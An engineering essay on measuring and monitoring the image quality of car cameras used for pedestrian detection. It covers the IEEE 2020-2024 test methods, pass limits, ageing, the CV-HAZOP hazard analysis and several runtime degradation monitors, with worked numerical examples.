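In 2016, automotive camera specialists formed the IEEE working group P2020. According to IEEE's white paper, carmakers and their suppliers had lacked a common language for image quality ever since the first cameras went into cars. A carmaker typically buys the camera from one supplier, which buys the lens and the sensor from others, and the camera suppliers could not translate what the carmaker wanted into clear requirements for the lens maker. Some people in the industry resorted to defining image quality as "FUN", short for fidelity, usefulness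 and naturalness, qualities that nobody can measure on a production line. This ambiguity raised project costs and caused friction between the companies.

Standards for phone cameras and industrial sensors already existed, but they did not suit automotive cameras. Through a fisheye lens, for example, an ordinary test chart covers too few pixels for a reliable measurement. Moving the chart closer may put it out of focus, and a bigger chart is hard to light evenly. Most of the older standards also dealt with images meant for people to view. According to the white paper, a loss of quality that a human viewer would accept can make a computer vision system fail suddenly.

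IEEE approved the resulting standard, IEEE 2020-2024, in December 2024 and published it in March 2025. It has about 300 pages and covers seven attributes, which Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 standard* lists. Imatest makes test software and took part in the working group.

| Attribute | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Sharpness | How much contrast remains at each fineness of detail |
| Noise | Unwanted variation in the camera's output |
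| Dynamic range | The span of brightness over which contrast stands out from the noise |
| Flare | Light in the image that does not come from the object shown there |
| Flicker | How well the camera records lamps that pulse |
| Contrast | How accurately and consistently the camera reproduces differences in brightness |
| Geometry | Whether an existing calibration is correct |

The group changed the definition of dynamic range, for example. The older definition depends only on the two extremes of brightness and ignores noisy levels in between. Image Engineering, a German maker of test equipment whose engineers also worked on the standard, explains in *IEEE-2020* that the new definition uses the ratio of contrast to noise. This makes it harder for a camera to get a high figure from brightness levels at which noise hides objects.

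The standard's published scope mentions no pass limits. The IEEE Standards Association says the standard's purpose is to specify methods and metrics so that companies measure consistently and have common reference points. A supplier could therefore follow every test correctly and still deliver a camera whose images are too blurred to show a pedestrian at 100 metres. Leaving limits out is reasonable because a parking camera and a motorway camera need different sharpness. But a safety case needs the limit more than any other number, and each manufacturer still has to find its own. The working group had planned a subgroup on image quality and safety, but in 2018 only the subgroups on flicker, human viewing and computer vision were active.

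### How three of the tests work

For sharpness, engineers photograph a square turned slightly out of line with the pixel grid. Imatest's *IEEE 2020-2024 Support* describes the chart, which has registration marks and patches of different grey tones around the square. The calculation runs in three steps:

1. The software uses the grey patches to work out how the camera translates light into pixel values in that part of the image, and reverses the translation. This deals with image processors that brighten dark regions and dim bright ones.
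2. It combines many rows of pixels across one edge of the square. Because the edge is tilted, each row crosses it at a slightly different point, and together the rows give a brightness profile much finer than one pixel.
3. It calculates how abruptly the brightness changes along this profile and converts the result into the MTF with a Fourier transform, which splits the profile into coarse and fine detail.

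Engineers can repeat this for squares at the centre and near the edges of the image.

There are two ways to measure flare. In the first, the camera looks at a bright chart with black patches, and any light it records in a patch beyond what the patch reflects is flare. For wide-angle cameras, the patches can sit on the inside of a dome. The second uses a lamp that produces a parallel beam, like sunlight, and a motorised mount that sets the angle between the beam and the camera. Imatest supports this second method and considers it more comprehensive. The chart gives an overall level of haze, whereas the beam can reveal a ghost that appears only when a headlamp is at a particular angle, for example 23 degrees to the left.

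The contrast test grew out of contrast detection probability, which the white paper had proposed for use along the whole imaging chain. *Contrast detection probability* (2019) called it the most important measure the group was working on. The published standard calls it contrast transfer accuracy (CTA), the probability that the camera reproduces the contrast in the scene accurately. Image Engineering reports testing several cameras while the standard was still in preparation. Six light boxes showed the camera patches at 216 brightness levels, from 0.005 to 50,000 candela per square metre, a ratio of ten million to one. The software compared random pixels from one patch with random pixels from another, for up to 23,220 pairs of patches, and built up the distribution of the contrasts that the camera recorded.

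For the pedestrian in the dark coat, with 20 units of light from the coat and 40 from the road, the true contrast is 0.33. Suppose engineers accept any recorded contrast within 50% of that value, or between 0.17 and 0.5. If each unit is one photon and there is no other noise, about four in five random pairs of pixels fall within these limits. When salt on the windscreen adds 200 units of scattered light to the light from each surface, fewer than one pair in 100 does. The resulting number therefore reflects both the lower contrast and the higher noise that the salt causes.

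In one of Image Engineering's examples, a camera with a single exposure did well in bright scenes and poorly in dark ones, and its score dropped to zero where the sensor saturated. The results appear as a map of brightness against contrast. Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors* notes that manufacturers can use such maps to write their own specifications, for example by marking the region where the probability must exceed 90 percent.

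The test conditions were favourable, however. Image Engineering worked at room temperature in a tunnel that kept out stray light, and if flare appeared, the engineers had to repeat the whole test with the camera at another distance or angle. These conditions make sense for measuring a sensor, but they exclude the low sun and dirty windscreen of the winter example. The flare test covers the sun, but engineers would have to put a dirty windscreen in front of the camera to include the dirt. Temperature is easier to include. According to Image Engineering's *Testing Contrast Transfer Accuracy (CTA)*, the company can run the contrast test with the camera in a climate chamber, behind a window. Heat adds noise and can also blur the image, because these cameras have a fixed focus.

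### One camera from specification to training data

Suppose a front camera has to show pedestrians at 100 metres. With the 50-degree lens assumed earlier, a leg and the gap beside it form a pattern of about 0.24 cycles per pixel at that distance. If experiments show that the detector needs half of the scene's contrast at this spatial frequency, the requirement for the finished car is an MTF of at least 0.5 at that frequency.

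The designers divide the permitted loss among the parts. To a first approximation the MTF values multiply, so a lens with 0.65, a sensor with 0.9 and a windscreen with 0.87 give about 0.51. The camera without the windscreen therefore needs 0.65 × 0.9, or 0.585. Braun (2019), in *The IEEE P2020 working group on automotive image quality*, pointed out that once size, cost or processing power is fixed, designers can usually improve one measure only by giving up some of another. For example, smaller pixels on a sensor of a given size record finer detail, but each collects less light, which makes the image noisier.

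At the end of the production line, a machine measures each camera against the limit. If the machine can be wrong by 0.03, the factory has to reject every camera that measures below 0.615 to be sure that the rest meet a limit of 0.585. Suppose that the cameras average 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The factory would reject 0.6 percent of them at 0.585 and 6.7 percent at 0.615. In a run of one million, it would therefore reject about 60,000 more cameras, many of which actually meet the limit. A run of that size is realistic, since Braun cites a press release from the supplier Valeo about the 100 millionth camera from a single Irish plant.

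The carmaker then mounts the camera behind the windscreen. Because the glass and the lens interact, the multiplication above is only a planning aid, and the value of 0.5 needs checking on assembled cars. Carmakers may not have done this routinely. In 2019, Braun listed it as an open question which optical properties of windscreens were measured on production lines. For refractive power, his later paper cites a German test standard from 1995, when very few cars had a camera behind the glass.

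The plant also calibrates the camera, determining exactly where it points and how its lens distorts the image. A common method is to park the car in front of targets at known positions. Small errors matter because many systems estimate a pedestrian's distance from the point where the feet meet the road. For a camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, that point is about 1.5 degrees below the horizon at 50 metres. If the calibration is wrong by a quarter of a degree, the system will estimate the distance as about 60 or 43 metres, depending on the direction of the error. IEEE 2020-2024 covers only checking that a calibration is correct. Imatest notes that the standard does not cover the calibration itself and will not in the future.

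The last step is to compare the camera with the images used to train and test the detector. Engineers need to know the lens, sensor settings, image processor software and windscreen used for those images, and the measured sharpness and noise of the cameras that recorded them. The test drives should include some cameras that only just passed the factory limit. If older recordings come from a sharper camera, engineers can blur them to match. Braun cites work by Lehmann and colleagues (2019) on adding realistic lens errors to existing recordings so that developers can reuse them. Recordings from a blurrier camera are less useful because the detail is already lost.

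### Deriving a limit from the detector

The whole chain depends on the limit, and few published studies derive one from a detector's performance. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, derived one for blemishes, the dark spots that appear when dust settles on the image sensor during manufacture. The team, from Valeo and the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, wanted to know how severe a blemish has to be before the factory should scrap the camera, so that the limit would catch bad cameras without wasting good ones.

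Clean factories produce few blemished cameras, so the researchers simulated the spots. They darkened a round area of each image, most strongly in the middle, and varied its diameter from 5 to 50 pixels and its peak darkening from 10 to 90 percent. They compared a simulated spot with a real one across four ranges of brightness and found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because so small a comparison could easily miss a difference.

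The researchers further trained YOLOv5m, a widely used open-source detector, on 70,000 clean images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They left out blemished images so that the network could not learn to ignore the spots. On clean validation images, the trained network missed 31 percent of cars and 51 percent of people.

In the first experiment, a stress test, the researchers placed a blemish on every object. Spots of up to 10 pixels made no noticeable difference. Spots of 50 pixels had almost no effect on average precision if they darkened the image by only 10 percent, but the darkest spots raised the share of missed objects by up to 12.8 percentage points. The effect depended strongly on object size. The table gives the diameter and darkening the researchers considered critical for each size group. Its distances are for an adult 1.7 metres tall and a third as wide, seen through the same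 50-degree lens.

| Area of the object in the image | Critical diameter | Critical darkening | Distance of an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 304 pixels | 20 pixels | 10% | beyond 77 m |
| 304–811 pixels | 20 pixels | 30% | 77–47 m |
| 811–2,947 pixels | 20 pixels | 30% | 47–25 m |
| Over 2,947 pixels | 50 pixels | 90% | under 25 m |

Even the largest and darkest spots in the experiment, shown in the last row, raised the misses among large objects by no more than 1 percent. Augustine and colleagues find this reassuring because the largest objects are the nearest. But in the pedestrian crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues, the car has to recognise people at 50 metres. At that distance an adult is about 47 pixels tall and 16 wide, so a 20-pixel spot can cover the whole width of the body.

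The second experiment scattered very dark spots at random until they covered a set share of the image. With 1 percent covered, the share of missed objects rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 percent over ten trials. One percent of a 1280 by 720 image is 9,216 pixels, or about 29 spots with a diameter of 20 pixels, which would be a very dirty sensor. The paper's worked example gives the same 9,216 pixels as 0.01 percent, so a factory should check the units before adopting its figures. The researchers also estimated that a randomly placed spot lands on an object about 11 percent of the time, nearly always on a large one. With 19 objects in an average image, the chance that every one has a spot on it is practically zero.

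Random placement understates the risk to a pedestrian on a collision course with the car. A blemish stays in the same place in every image. If the car is driving straight ahead, the pedestrian also stays in almost the same direction, and their chest, at roughly the height of the camera, hardly moves in the image as the car approaches. At 60 km/h, a badly placed spot could cover part of the same person for the 1.5 seconds between 50 and 25 metres, or 45 images in a row. Augustine and colleagues tested single images, so their experiments could not show this. A sensible inspection limit would be stricter for spots in the middle of the image, where distant pedestrians appear, than for spots in the sky.

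They also argue that their figures are an upper bound on the harm, because commercial detectors probably cope better. This isn't certain. The detector in the study missed half of the people in clean images, and a spot can't make it lose someone it would have missed anyway. A better detector finds more small and faint pedestrians, who may be the first to disappear behind a spot. The study is most useful as a method, and a manufacturer would need to repeat it with its own detector, on video, with the sizes and positions of particles from its own factory.

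### Ageing

Critics of this approach point out that measuring a camera when it is new is a poor guide to its quality in its eighth year. Defenders can reply that engineers in other fields routinely specify how parts must perform at the end of their service lives. If a camera must deliver an MTF value of 0.51 in year eight and loses 15 percent of its sharpness by then, it needs a value of 0.6 when new.

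To set this margin, the manufacturer has to know how fast cameras age. A measurement standard helps because engineers can test cameras from eight-year-old cars with the same method used in the factory and compare the results. If 300 randomly chosen cameras of that age all pass, the manufacturer can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of such cameras would fail. But these results arrive eight years after the first cars of that model went on sale.

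Until then the manufacturer depends on accelerated ageing in the laboratory, which Stowe and colleagues suspect misses damage such as stone chips and road tar. Regular inspections could catch some of it, but a scratch can go unnoticed for nearly two years if inspections are two years apart. No margin in sharpness helps against mud, which can cover the lens of even a new car. Braun's 2019 presentation listed "Ageing, Dirt, Replacement?" last among its open questions about windscreens.

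### Variants and replaced windscreens

A manufacturer also rarely has just one imaging chain. With two lens suppliers, three windscreen suppliers, two versions of the image processor's software and four car models, there are 48 combinations. Recording a full set of test drives with each would be very expensive.

Engineers can get around this by measuring sharpness, noise and contrast on all 48 combinations in the laboratory and testing the detector only on those with the most extreme results. If the detector works at these extremes, they can argue that it also works with the combinations in between. The argument fails if the measures leave out something that the detector is sensitive to, and researchers still dispute whether MTF and similar measures predict detector failures.

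Windscreen replacement is harder to control because it happens in thousands of workshops. Many carmakers require the workshop to recalibrate the camera afterwards, but calibration checks where the camera points, not whether its image is sharp, so a blurred camera can pass. Printing a tilted edge on the calibration target would be a cheap way to let the workshop measure sharpness at the same time. The workshop would also need a sharpness limit from the carmaker and permission to reject new glass that fails it.

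The standard may become more useful here. IEEE has authorised a new P2020 project whose scope adds the effects of the system's dynamic behaviour and of vehicle integration (how being part of a car affects the camera's image quality). The 2024 edition's scope mentions neither.

### Whether the list of degradations is complete

A manufacturer can test only for degradations that somebody has thought of. The usual response is to search for them systematically. In 2015, *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, adapted hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that became established in the chemical industry. Engineers at a chemical plant take each pipe and vessel, list its parameters, such as flow and temperature, and ask what would happen with none, more, less or the reverse of each. These prompts, called guide words, make the engineers consider deviations they might otherwise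 miss.

Zendel and colleagues, from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, treated computer vision as a flow of information and defined a hazard as anything that causes information to be lost. They divided the flow into seven locations: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Combining the locations' 52 parameters with 17 guide words produced 884 prompts, and at least three of the researchers worked through each location. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year.

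For example, the guide word "less" applied to exposure time gives an image too dark to show detail. "Where else" applied to the lens aperture leads to reflections between the lenses. These can project the outline of the aperture into the image, where the algorithm may mistake it for an object. Some prompts produced several hazards and others none. The final list had 947 entries.

The researchers then checked whether the list was useful for stereo vision, which calculates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 of the listed hazards relevant and looked for them in three public datasets. Two indoor datasets contained 34 and 57 of these hazards. KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, contained 76, or about a quarter. All three often lacked effects of the sensor, of the medium and of several light sources together. So a developer who tested only on these images would have little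 evidence about many kinds of camera degradation.

They also tested whether the hazards cause errors by marking the affected areas in the images and running six stereo algorithms. For every combination of algorithm and dataset, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the marked areas as in the whole image. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the true distances had also failed on many of the difficult surfaces. None of the six algorithms was a neural network that detects pedestrians, so a carmaker would have to repeat the test with its own detector.

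In *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, Zendel (2023) describes how he and his colleagues extended the method by using the list to choose difficult images for WildDash. This dataset of road scenes from around the world shows how much each hazard reduces an algorithm's performance. It also contains negative tests, images so far outside the specification that an algorithm should report a failure. A detector behind a mud-covered lens should likewise report a failure, but an ordinary test set gives no credit for doing so.

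CV-HAZOP can't guarantee that the list is complete. The researchers did not consider it final, and by 2023 it had grown to 1,470 entries. Zendel writes that test data can never fully match the open world in which these systems operate. The guide words prompt the experts, who still have to recognise each hazard. The list also doesn't include how often each hazard occurs, and it mostly treats hazards one at a time. Some degradations interact, as obstruction and windscreen distortion do, and the original 947 entries form almost 450,000 pairs.

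A manufacturer can depend less on the list by setting limits for effects as well as causes. A specification that requires a minimum contrast covers any film on the windscreen that lowers contrast, including one that nobody has listed. But an unlisted film is unlikely to be on the glass when the factory measures the camera, so the limit protects the pedestrian only if someone, or something in the car, measures the contrast again once the film is there.

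## The case for measuring quality while driving

A factory test cannot account for a film that settles on the windscreen in the car's fifth winter. Many perception-safety researchers therefore think that, in an open world, a manufacturer can determine signal quality only while the car is in operation. They want a monitor in the car that estimates the quality of every image.

In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that measures taken before release are often not enough and that the system also has to detect problems while it is running. They reason that images can vary in so many ways that nobody can validate a network over its whole operational design domain, and that because the network learned from examples, no written specification shows where its abilities end.

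A monitor that measures contrast could detect a film on the windscreen whatever it is made of. But a car on the road has no test chart in front of it, so each monitoring method needs a substitute for the chart, and the methods differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Checks on the camera and the link

The simplest checks don't depend on what the image shows. The camera attaches a counter and a checksum to each frame. The checksum is a short number calculated from the pixel data, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the data changed on the way, the two results almost certainly differ. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so it misses random corruption in about one of every 4.3 billion corrupted frames. The counter skips values when frames are lost and stops advancing when the image freezes. A time stamp shows how old the frame is.

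Many sensors can also output a test pattern that the computer knows in advance, either on command or in extra rows outside the visible image. Any deviation points to a fault in the electronics after the point where the pattern enters. A thermometer on the chip indicates how much noise to expect, since leakage current rises steeply with temperature. Pixels under an opaque cover at the edge of the sensor provide a more direct measurement, because they receive no light and their signal consists of leakage and noise.

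These checks seldom raise false alarms because the correct answer is known exactly. They suit the faults that ISO 26262 covers, but a camera behind a salt-covered windscreen would pass them all because it delivers the poor image without error.

NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* checks both the link and the image, though for fixed cameras rather than cameras in vehicles. In a learning phase, the software records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, level of detail and colour. Afterwards it declares a camera invalid if the video stream is lost, if missing data packets corrupt the stream, or if the image stays outside the normal range, as it would with a blocked or fogged lens. At start-up it treats every camera as invalid until it has received a run of healthy frames. Operators have to repeat the learning phase if the camera's mounting or scene changes. In a car the scene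 changes constantly, so the normal range would have to be wide enough to include tunnels, snowfields and empty motorways at night, and more degraded images would then fall within it too.

### Rules and soiling detectors

Other monitors check for particular conditions. *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision* (Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, 2017) proposes rules for cameras on farm machines. Each rule calculates one number and compares it with a threshold.

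| What the rule calculates | Condition it can indicate |
|---|---|
| Share of brightness levels that occur in more than 100 pixels | Wrong exposure |
| Difference between the most and least common of these levels, as a share of all pixels | Covered lens |
| Share of the image's energy that remains after filtering out coarse detail | Blur |
| Largest connected area that is almost black or almost white | Covered lens or overexposure |
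| Share of image areas that have moved since the previous frame | Frozen image |

The rules are deliberately simple because certification bodies often assess safety software by reading its code. A reviewer can follow them line by line, which is hardly possible with the millions of weights in a neural network. Ingibergsson and colleagues also proposed three grades, good, warning and bad, so that a machine could slow down before it had to stop.

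Simple rules can fail to distinguish a degraded camera from an unusual scene. An unlit road at night produces an image with few brightness levels and large black areas, as a covered lens does. When a car is waiting at a red light, its images may show almost no movement, much like those from a frozen camera. The frame counter can distinguish these last two cases, which is a good reason to combine image rules with checks on the link.

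Soiling detectors can distinguish dirt from the scene by its appearance or its lack of movement. Dirt is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a soft-edged patch or shadow. A neural network such as TiledSoilingNet can learn this appearance from labelled images of dirty lenses and then estimate how much of each tile of the image is covered. Dirt also stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so software can compare frames over a minute of driving and mark the tiles that don't change.

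The comparison over time needs no examples of dirt, but it works only when the car is moving, and it can mistake the sky or the car's own bonnet for dirt because they also change very little. The network can detect dirt from a single frame, but it depends on its training examples. An even film of salt is hard for both methods to detect because it has no edges and the scene continues to move behind it.

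### Scores that need no reference image

A program can easily grade a photograph if it has a perfect copy for comparison. Since a car never has one, it needs a no-reference score, calculated from the image alone. Two widely used scores, BRISQUE and NIQE, rely on a regularity in ordinary photographs. For each pixel, the program compares the brightness with that of the surrounding pixels:

normalised value = (pixel − local mean) / (local standard deviation + a small constant)

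A histogram of these values has nearly the same bell shape in clean photographs of almost any subject. Noise, blur and compression each distort the bell in a different way. BRISQUE describes its shape with 36 numbers and turns them into a score with a model fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs. NIQE needs no ratings because it measures how far an image's numbers are from those of a collection of clean photographs.

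The normalisation largely hides the loss of contrast in the winter example. The pedestrian's coat gives 20 units of light and the road 40, so the local mean at the edge between them is about 30, and the coat is 10 below it. The salt adds 200 units everywhere, which raises the coat to 220 and the mean to 230. The coat is still 10 below the mean, and the standard deviation is unchanged. The contrast has dropped from 0.33 to 0.04, but the normalised values are the same apart from the added noise. A manufacturer that uses such a score should therefore measure contrast separately.

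These scores also describe the whole image and reflect what people find pleasing. Shiva Aher of the Georgia Institute of Technology objects in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* that a detector may still work well on an image that is slightly poor everywhere, while a small defect over a pedestrian barely affects the overall statistics.

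### The Global Sensor Health Index

Learned monitors replace the fixed formula with a neural network. One option is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If developers train it only on normal images, it rebuilds unusual ones badly, and the size of the error serves as a warning. Developers do not have to list the possible degradations. But a clean image of an unfamiliar street can also produce a large error, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that the autoencoder and the detector may do well on different images. Two monitors published in 2026 instead learn from images that their developers deliberately degraded.

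Aher's monitor estimates the severity of twelve degradations from a single image, on a scale from 0 for a clean image to 1 for the strongest version in the simulation. It combines them into a Global Sensor Health Index, H:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

Here s is the severity of a degradation and w is its risk weight. An index H of 0.9 or more counts as healthy, from 0.6 to 0.9 as degraded, and below 0.6 as critical. Lens occlusion has the highest weight, 1.84, and compression the lowest, 0.76. If lens occlusion has a severity of 0.3 and all other severities are zero, H is 0.7 to the power of 1.84, or 0.52, which is critical. Compression of the same severity gives 0.7 to the power of 0.76, or 0.76, which is only degraded. With both at once, H is 0.52 × 0.76, or about 0.40.

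The multiplication lets one serious problem dominate the result. A weighted average of the twelve severities would be 0.04 for the occluded lens, giving a health of 0.96, well within the healthy range. The separate severities remain available to help choose a response, since a camera can adjust its settings to compensate for low light but not for mud.

For training, Aher took clean images from KITTI, left some unchanged, and added artificial degradations of random severity to the rest, usually one per image and sometimes two. Fog and defocus depend on distance, so the simulation used estimated depth to make distant objects foggier. Because the software set the severity of each degradation, Aher could use the formula to calculate the correct index for every training image. Once trained, the monitor takes only the camera image as input.

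On test images, the estimated index differed from the formula's value by 0.064 on average. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but fog of severity 0.3 has an index of 0.63, and a typical error could move it into the critical range. The average error measures only how well the network reproduces the formula. The formula's weights are Aher's judgement of how dangerous each degradation is, so a small error does not confirm that 0.6 is the right threshold for reacting.

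To find out whether the monitor warns early enough, Aher increased the severity of each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8, a popular open-source detector, on the same images. The monitor warned when the index fell below 0.8. Aher counted YOLOv8 as having failed when its average precision fell 20 percent below its value on clean images. The lead is the difference in severity between the warning and the failure.

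| Degradation | Risk weight | Index at severity 0.3 | Lead before YOLOv8 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens occlusion | 1.84 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 1.54 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| Fog | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Low light | 1.30 | 0.63 | 0.3 |
| Snow | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Rain | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| Compression | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.9 |

The average lead is 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across the seven degradations. In the other five (defocus, glare, vignetting, sensor noise and exposure shift), YOLOv8 never reached the failure point, even at full severity. The monitor warned in those cases too, which was inevitable because the formula makes the index zero whenever any severity reaches 1.

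The longest lead in the table, 0.9 for compression, is the least convincing. According to the formula, compression should push the index below 0.8 only at a severity of about 0.25. Because the severity scale ends at 1, a lead of 0.9 means that the monitor warned at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives an index of at least 0.92. The monitor must have overestimated the damage, which in a car would be a false alarm.

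A lead measured in severity units gives the car less time when conditions worsen faster. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to full severity over ten minutes, a lead of 0.5 gives the car five minutes. If the car drives into a fog bank and the same change takes two seconds, the same lead gives it one second. A splash of mud can cover the lens between one frame and the next, which leaves the car no warning time.

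Aher compared the index with five other signals. BRISQUE, NIQE, a similar score called PIQE and YOLOv8's own confidence all gave no warning before the detector failed. A general measure of how far an image differs from clean ones gave a lead of 0.19. The index also followed the detector's average precision most closely, with a correlation of 0.95 against 0.90 for confidence. However, any of these signals would warn earlier with a stricter threshold, but it would also raise more false alarms. A fair comparison would set every signal to the same false-alarm rate on clean images, and Aher does not report such a comparison.

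The test on real weather used DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad conditions. Without further training, the monitor recognised fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each class) of 84.2 percent, which is encouraging for a network trained only on simulated weather. But DAWN does not record how severe the degradation is in each image, so the test could not check the index. Aher acknowledges this and suggests measuring visibility, lens dirt, lighting and detector performance together on real drives.

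### Degradation manifolds

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB present a monitor that measures how far an image is from normal, rather than estimating named severities. It uses information from the detector's own internal layers.

A detector converts an image into many intermediate numbers before it reports any objects. Becker and colleagues added a small network that condenses these numbers into a single point in an abstract space. They trained it so that the position of the point depends on how an image is degraded and not on what it shows:

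1. They take two clean images of different subjects and apply the same random sequence of degradations to both, for example blur, then noise, then compression.
2. They train the network to place the two images close together, and far from images with other sequences.
3. They also cut out the central half of each degraded image and enlarge it to the original size, which loses some detail. The network has to place these enlargements apart from the originals, so it learns to notice small differences in quality.
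4. They average the points of clean images to obtain a reference point, called the pristine prototype.

The training minimises a quantity called contrastive loss. For an image a with partner b, it is

loss = −log( e^(cos(a,b)/T) / sum of e^(cos(a,x)/T) over b and the images x to be kept apart )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two points, seen from the centre of the space, and T is a constant that controls how strongly close neighbours count. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to the other images. The region in which the points end up is the degradation manifold.

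The monitor's score is one minus the cosine of the angle between an image's point and the prototype. An angle of 10 degrees gives 0.015 and an angle of 60 degrees gives 0.5. Engineers use clean images to set the alarm threshold, based on how many false alarms they will accept. They may have to set it again for a different camera.

Becker and colleagues trained the monitor on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested it with a partly different set of artificial degradations at five levels of severity. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 50 percent is no better than chance.

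| Monitor | Mildest level | Middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Network trained to label images clean or degraded | 85.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| BRISQUE | 74.7% | 79.1% | 82.5% |
| ARNIQA, a learned quality measure | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Histograms of the detector's internal activity | 64.4% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Detector confidence | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% |

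All rows except ARNIQA, BRISQUE and detector confidence use internal layers of the same YOLOv10 detector. The confidence row shows the variant that did best at the strongest level. Confidence is almost useless for mild degradation. At the mildest level, only the networks that Becker and colleagues had themselves trained on degraded images did better than BRISQUE, which dates from 2012. Most of the manifold's advantage seems to come from that training. A plain clean-or-degraded classifier was only three points behind the manifold at the mildest level, though it was seven points behind at the strongest.

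Real weather was harder, with an AUROC of 69 percent for heavy snow in one driving dataset and 65 percent for heavy rain in another. After the researchers added simulated weather to the training, these figures rose to 72 and 89 percent. They chose images with clearly visible bad weather, so performance would probably be lower on an ordinary drive, which has many borderline cases.

The score also shows whether an image is degraded more reliably than it shows how badly. For several kinds of blur and noise, the average distance from the prototype stopped growing or shrank slightly as the degradation increased. A manufacturer that wants the car to react when the detector starts to miss pedestrians could not identify that point from the distance alone.

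The monitor added only 0.67 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop graphics card. It leaves the detector unchanged because the two need conflicting training. A detector should find a pedestrian whether the image is sharp or blurred, so it is trained to ignore image quality, while the monitor is trained to respond to it. When the researchers trained one network for both tasks, it detected objects less well.

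### Degradations that the monitor never saw

The argument for monitoring starts from the fact that nobody can list every degradation in advance. Learned monitors still depend on such a list, because someone has to choose the degradations used in training. Aher names several faults that the twelve categories omit, including dead pixels, a misaligned lens, a wiper crossing the view and long-term sensor ageing. The monitor may still react to an unfamiliar fault, but it would not reliably identify the cause. Even lens occlusion is only partly represented, since the simulation used soft, refracting blobs, which resemble water drops more than mud.

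Combined degradations are a further difficulty. Aher simulated at most two at once and expects the monitor to underestimate health in unfamiliar mixtures, such as a dirty windscreen with road spray and reflections. That would be the safer error, but drivers might stop trusting a system that often withdraws for no apparent reason.

A monitor can recognise some degradations it was not trained on. The monitor from Becker and colleagues had no weather in its training, yet it separated images with artificial fog from clean ones with an AUROC of about 99 percent. It also worked on KITTI's street scenes without retraining, with an AUROC of 94 to 98.5 percent.

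The monitor can also miss degradations on its list. Its training included changes in brightness and contrast, but darkened images scored around 50 percent at four of the five levels. One type of contrast change scored 57 percent at the strongest level, while another scored above 98 percent at every level. A light spatter of droplets scored 55 percent, and real light snow scored 51 percent until the researchers added simulated weather. Some of these images may be harmless, because clean photographs also vary in brightness. But an average over many degradations can hide one that the monitor barely detects, so a manufacturer should check the result for each degradation separately, including real salt on a windscreen.

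### Small blocked areas

A dust spot 20 pixels wide covers about 314 pixels, or 0.03 percent of a 1,280 by 720 image, so it hardly changes a quality score averaged over the whole image. But it can cover the whole width of a pedestrian at 50 metres.

Many monitors also shrink the image before they analyse it. Aher measured the speed of the health monitor on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Reducing a 1,280-pixel width to 224 leaves the spot less than four pixels wide and removes every pattern finer than about 0.09 cycles per original pixel. The legs of a pedestrian at 100 metres form a finer pattern (0.24 cycles per pixel), so a monitor working on the smaller image could not detect whether the camera still shows them. Monitors therefore need to measure sharpness at full resolution, at least where distant pedestrians appear in the image.

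Dividing the image into tiles makes small spots easier to detect. A 1,280 by 720 image has 144 tiles of 80 by 80 pixels, and the same spot covers 5 percent of one tile instead of 0.03 percent of the image. Aher's monitor produces a finer map of unreliable areas and can average it within each box the detector reports, giving every detected object a reliability value that helps in judging doubtful detections. A pedestrian the detector has missed has no box to average over, so the car should also check the map along its planned path.

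### A monitor that shares the detector's pixels

A monitor and a detector that read the same image can fail for the same reason. If the camera delivers a dark image, the image does not show whether the road is dark or something is covering the lens. Monitors that share the detector's internal layers, as degradation manifolds do, also depend on the same software and hardware. A safety case therefore cannot multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent. If each failed independently on 1 percent of images, both would fail on 1 in 10,000, but if they always failed on the same images, both would fail on 1 in 100.

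A monitor has to read a camera's pixels to judge their quality, since a clean image from another camera doesn't show whether this one is muddy. It can also use evidence from other sources. A clock and a map show whether the sun should be low ahead, and a rain sensor helps to distinguish drops on the glass from a lens that is out of focus. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that compare a perception network's output with a laser scanner, or look for disagreements between two cameras to find objects that the detector missed. Such comparisons suit object detection because they involve positions and distances, but they need a second sensor that still works, and heavy fog can affect both sensors.

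### False alarms

A camera running at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the monitor wrongly raises an alarm on one clean frame in 10,000, it will raise about 11 false alarms an hour, or nearly 4,000 a year for someone who drives an hour a day.

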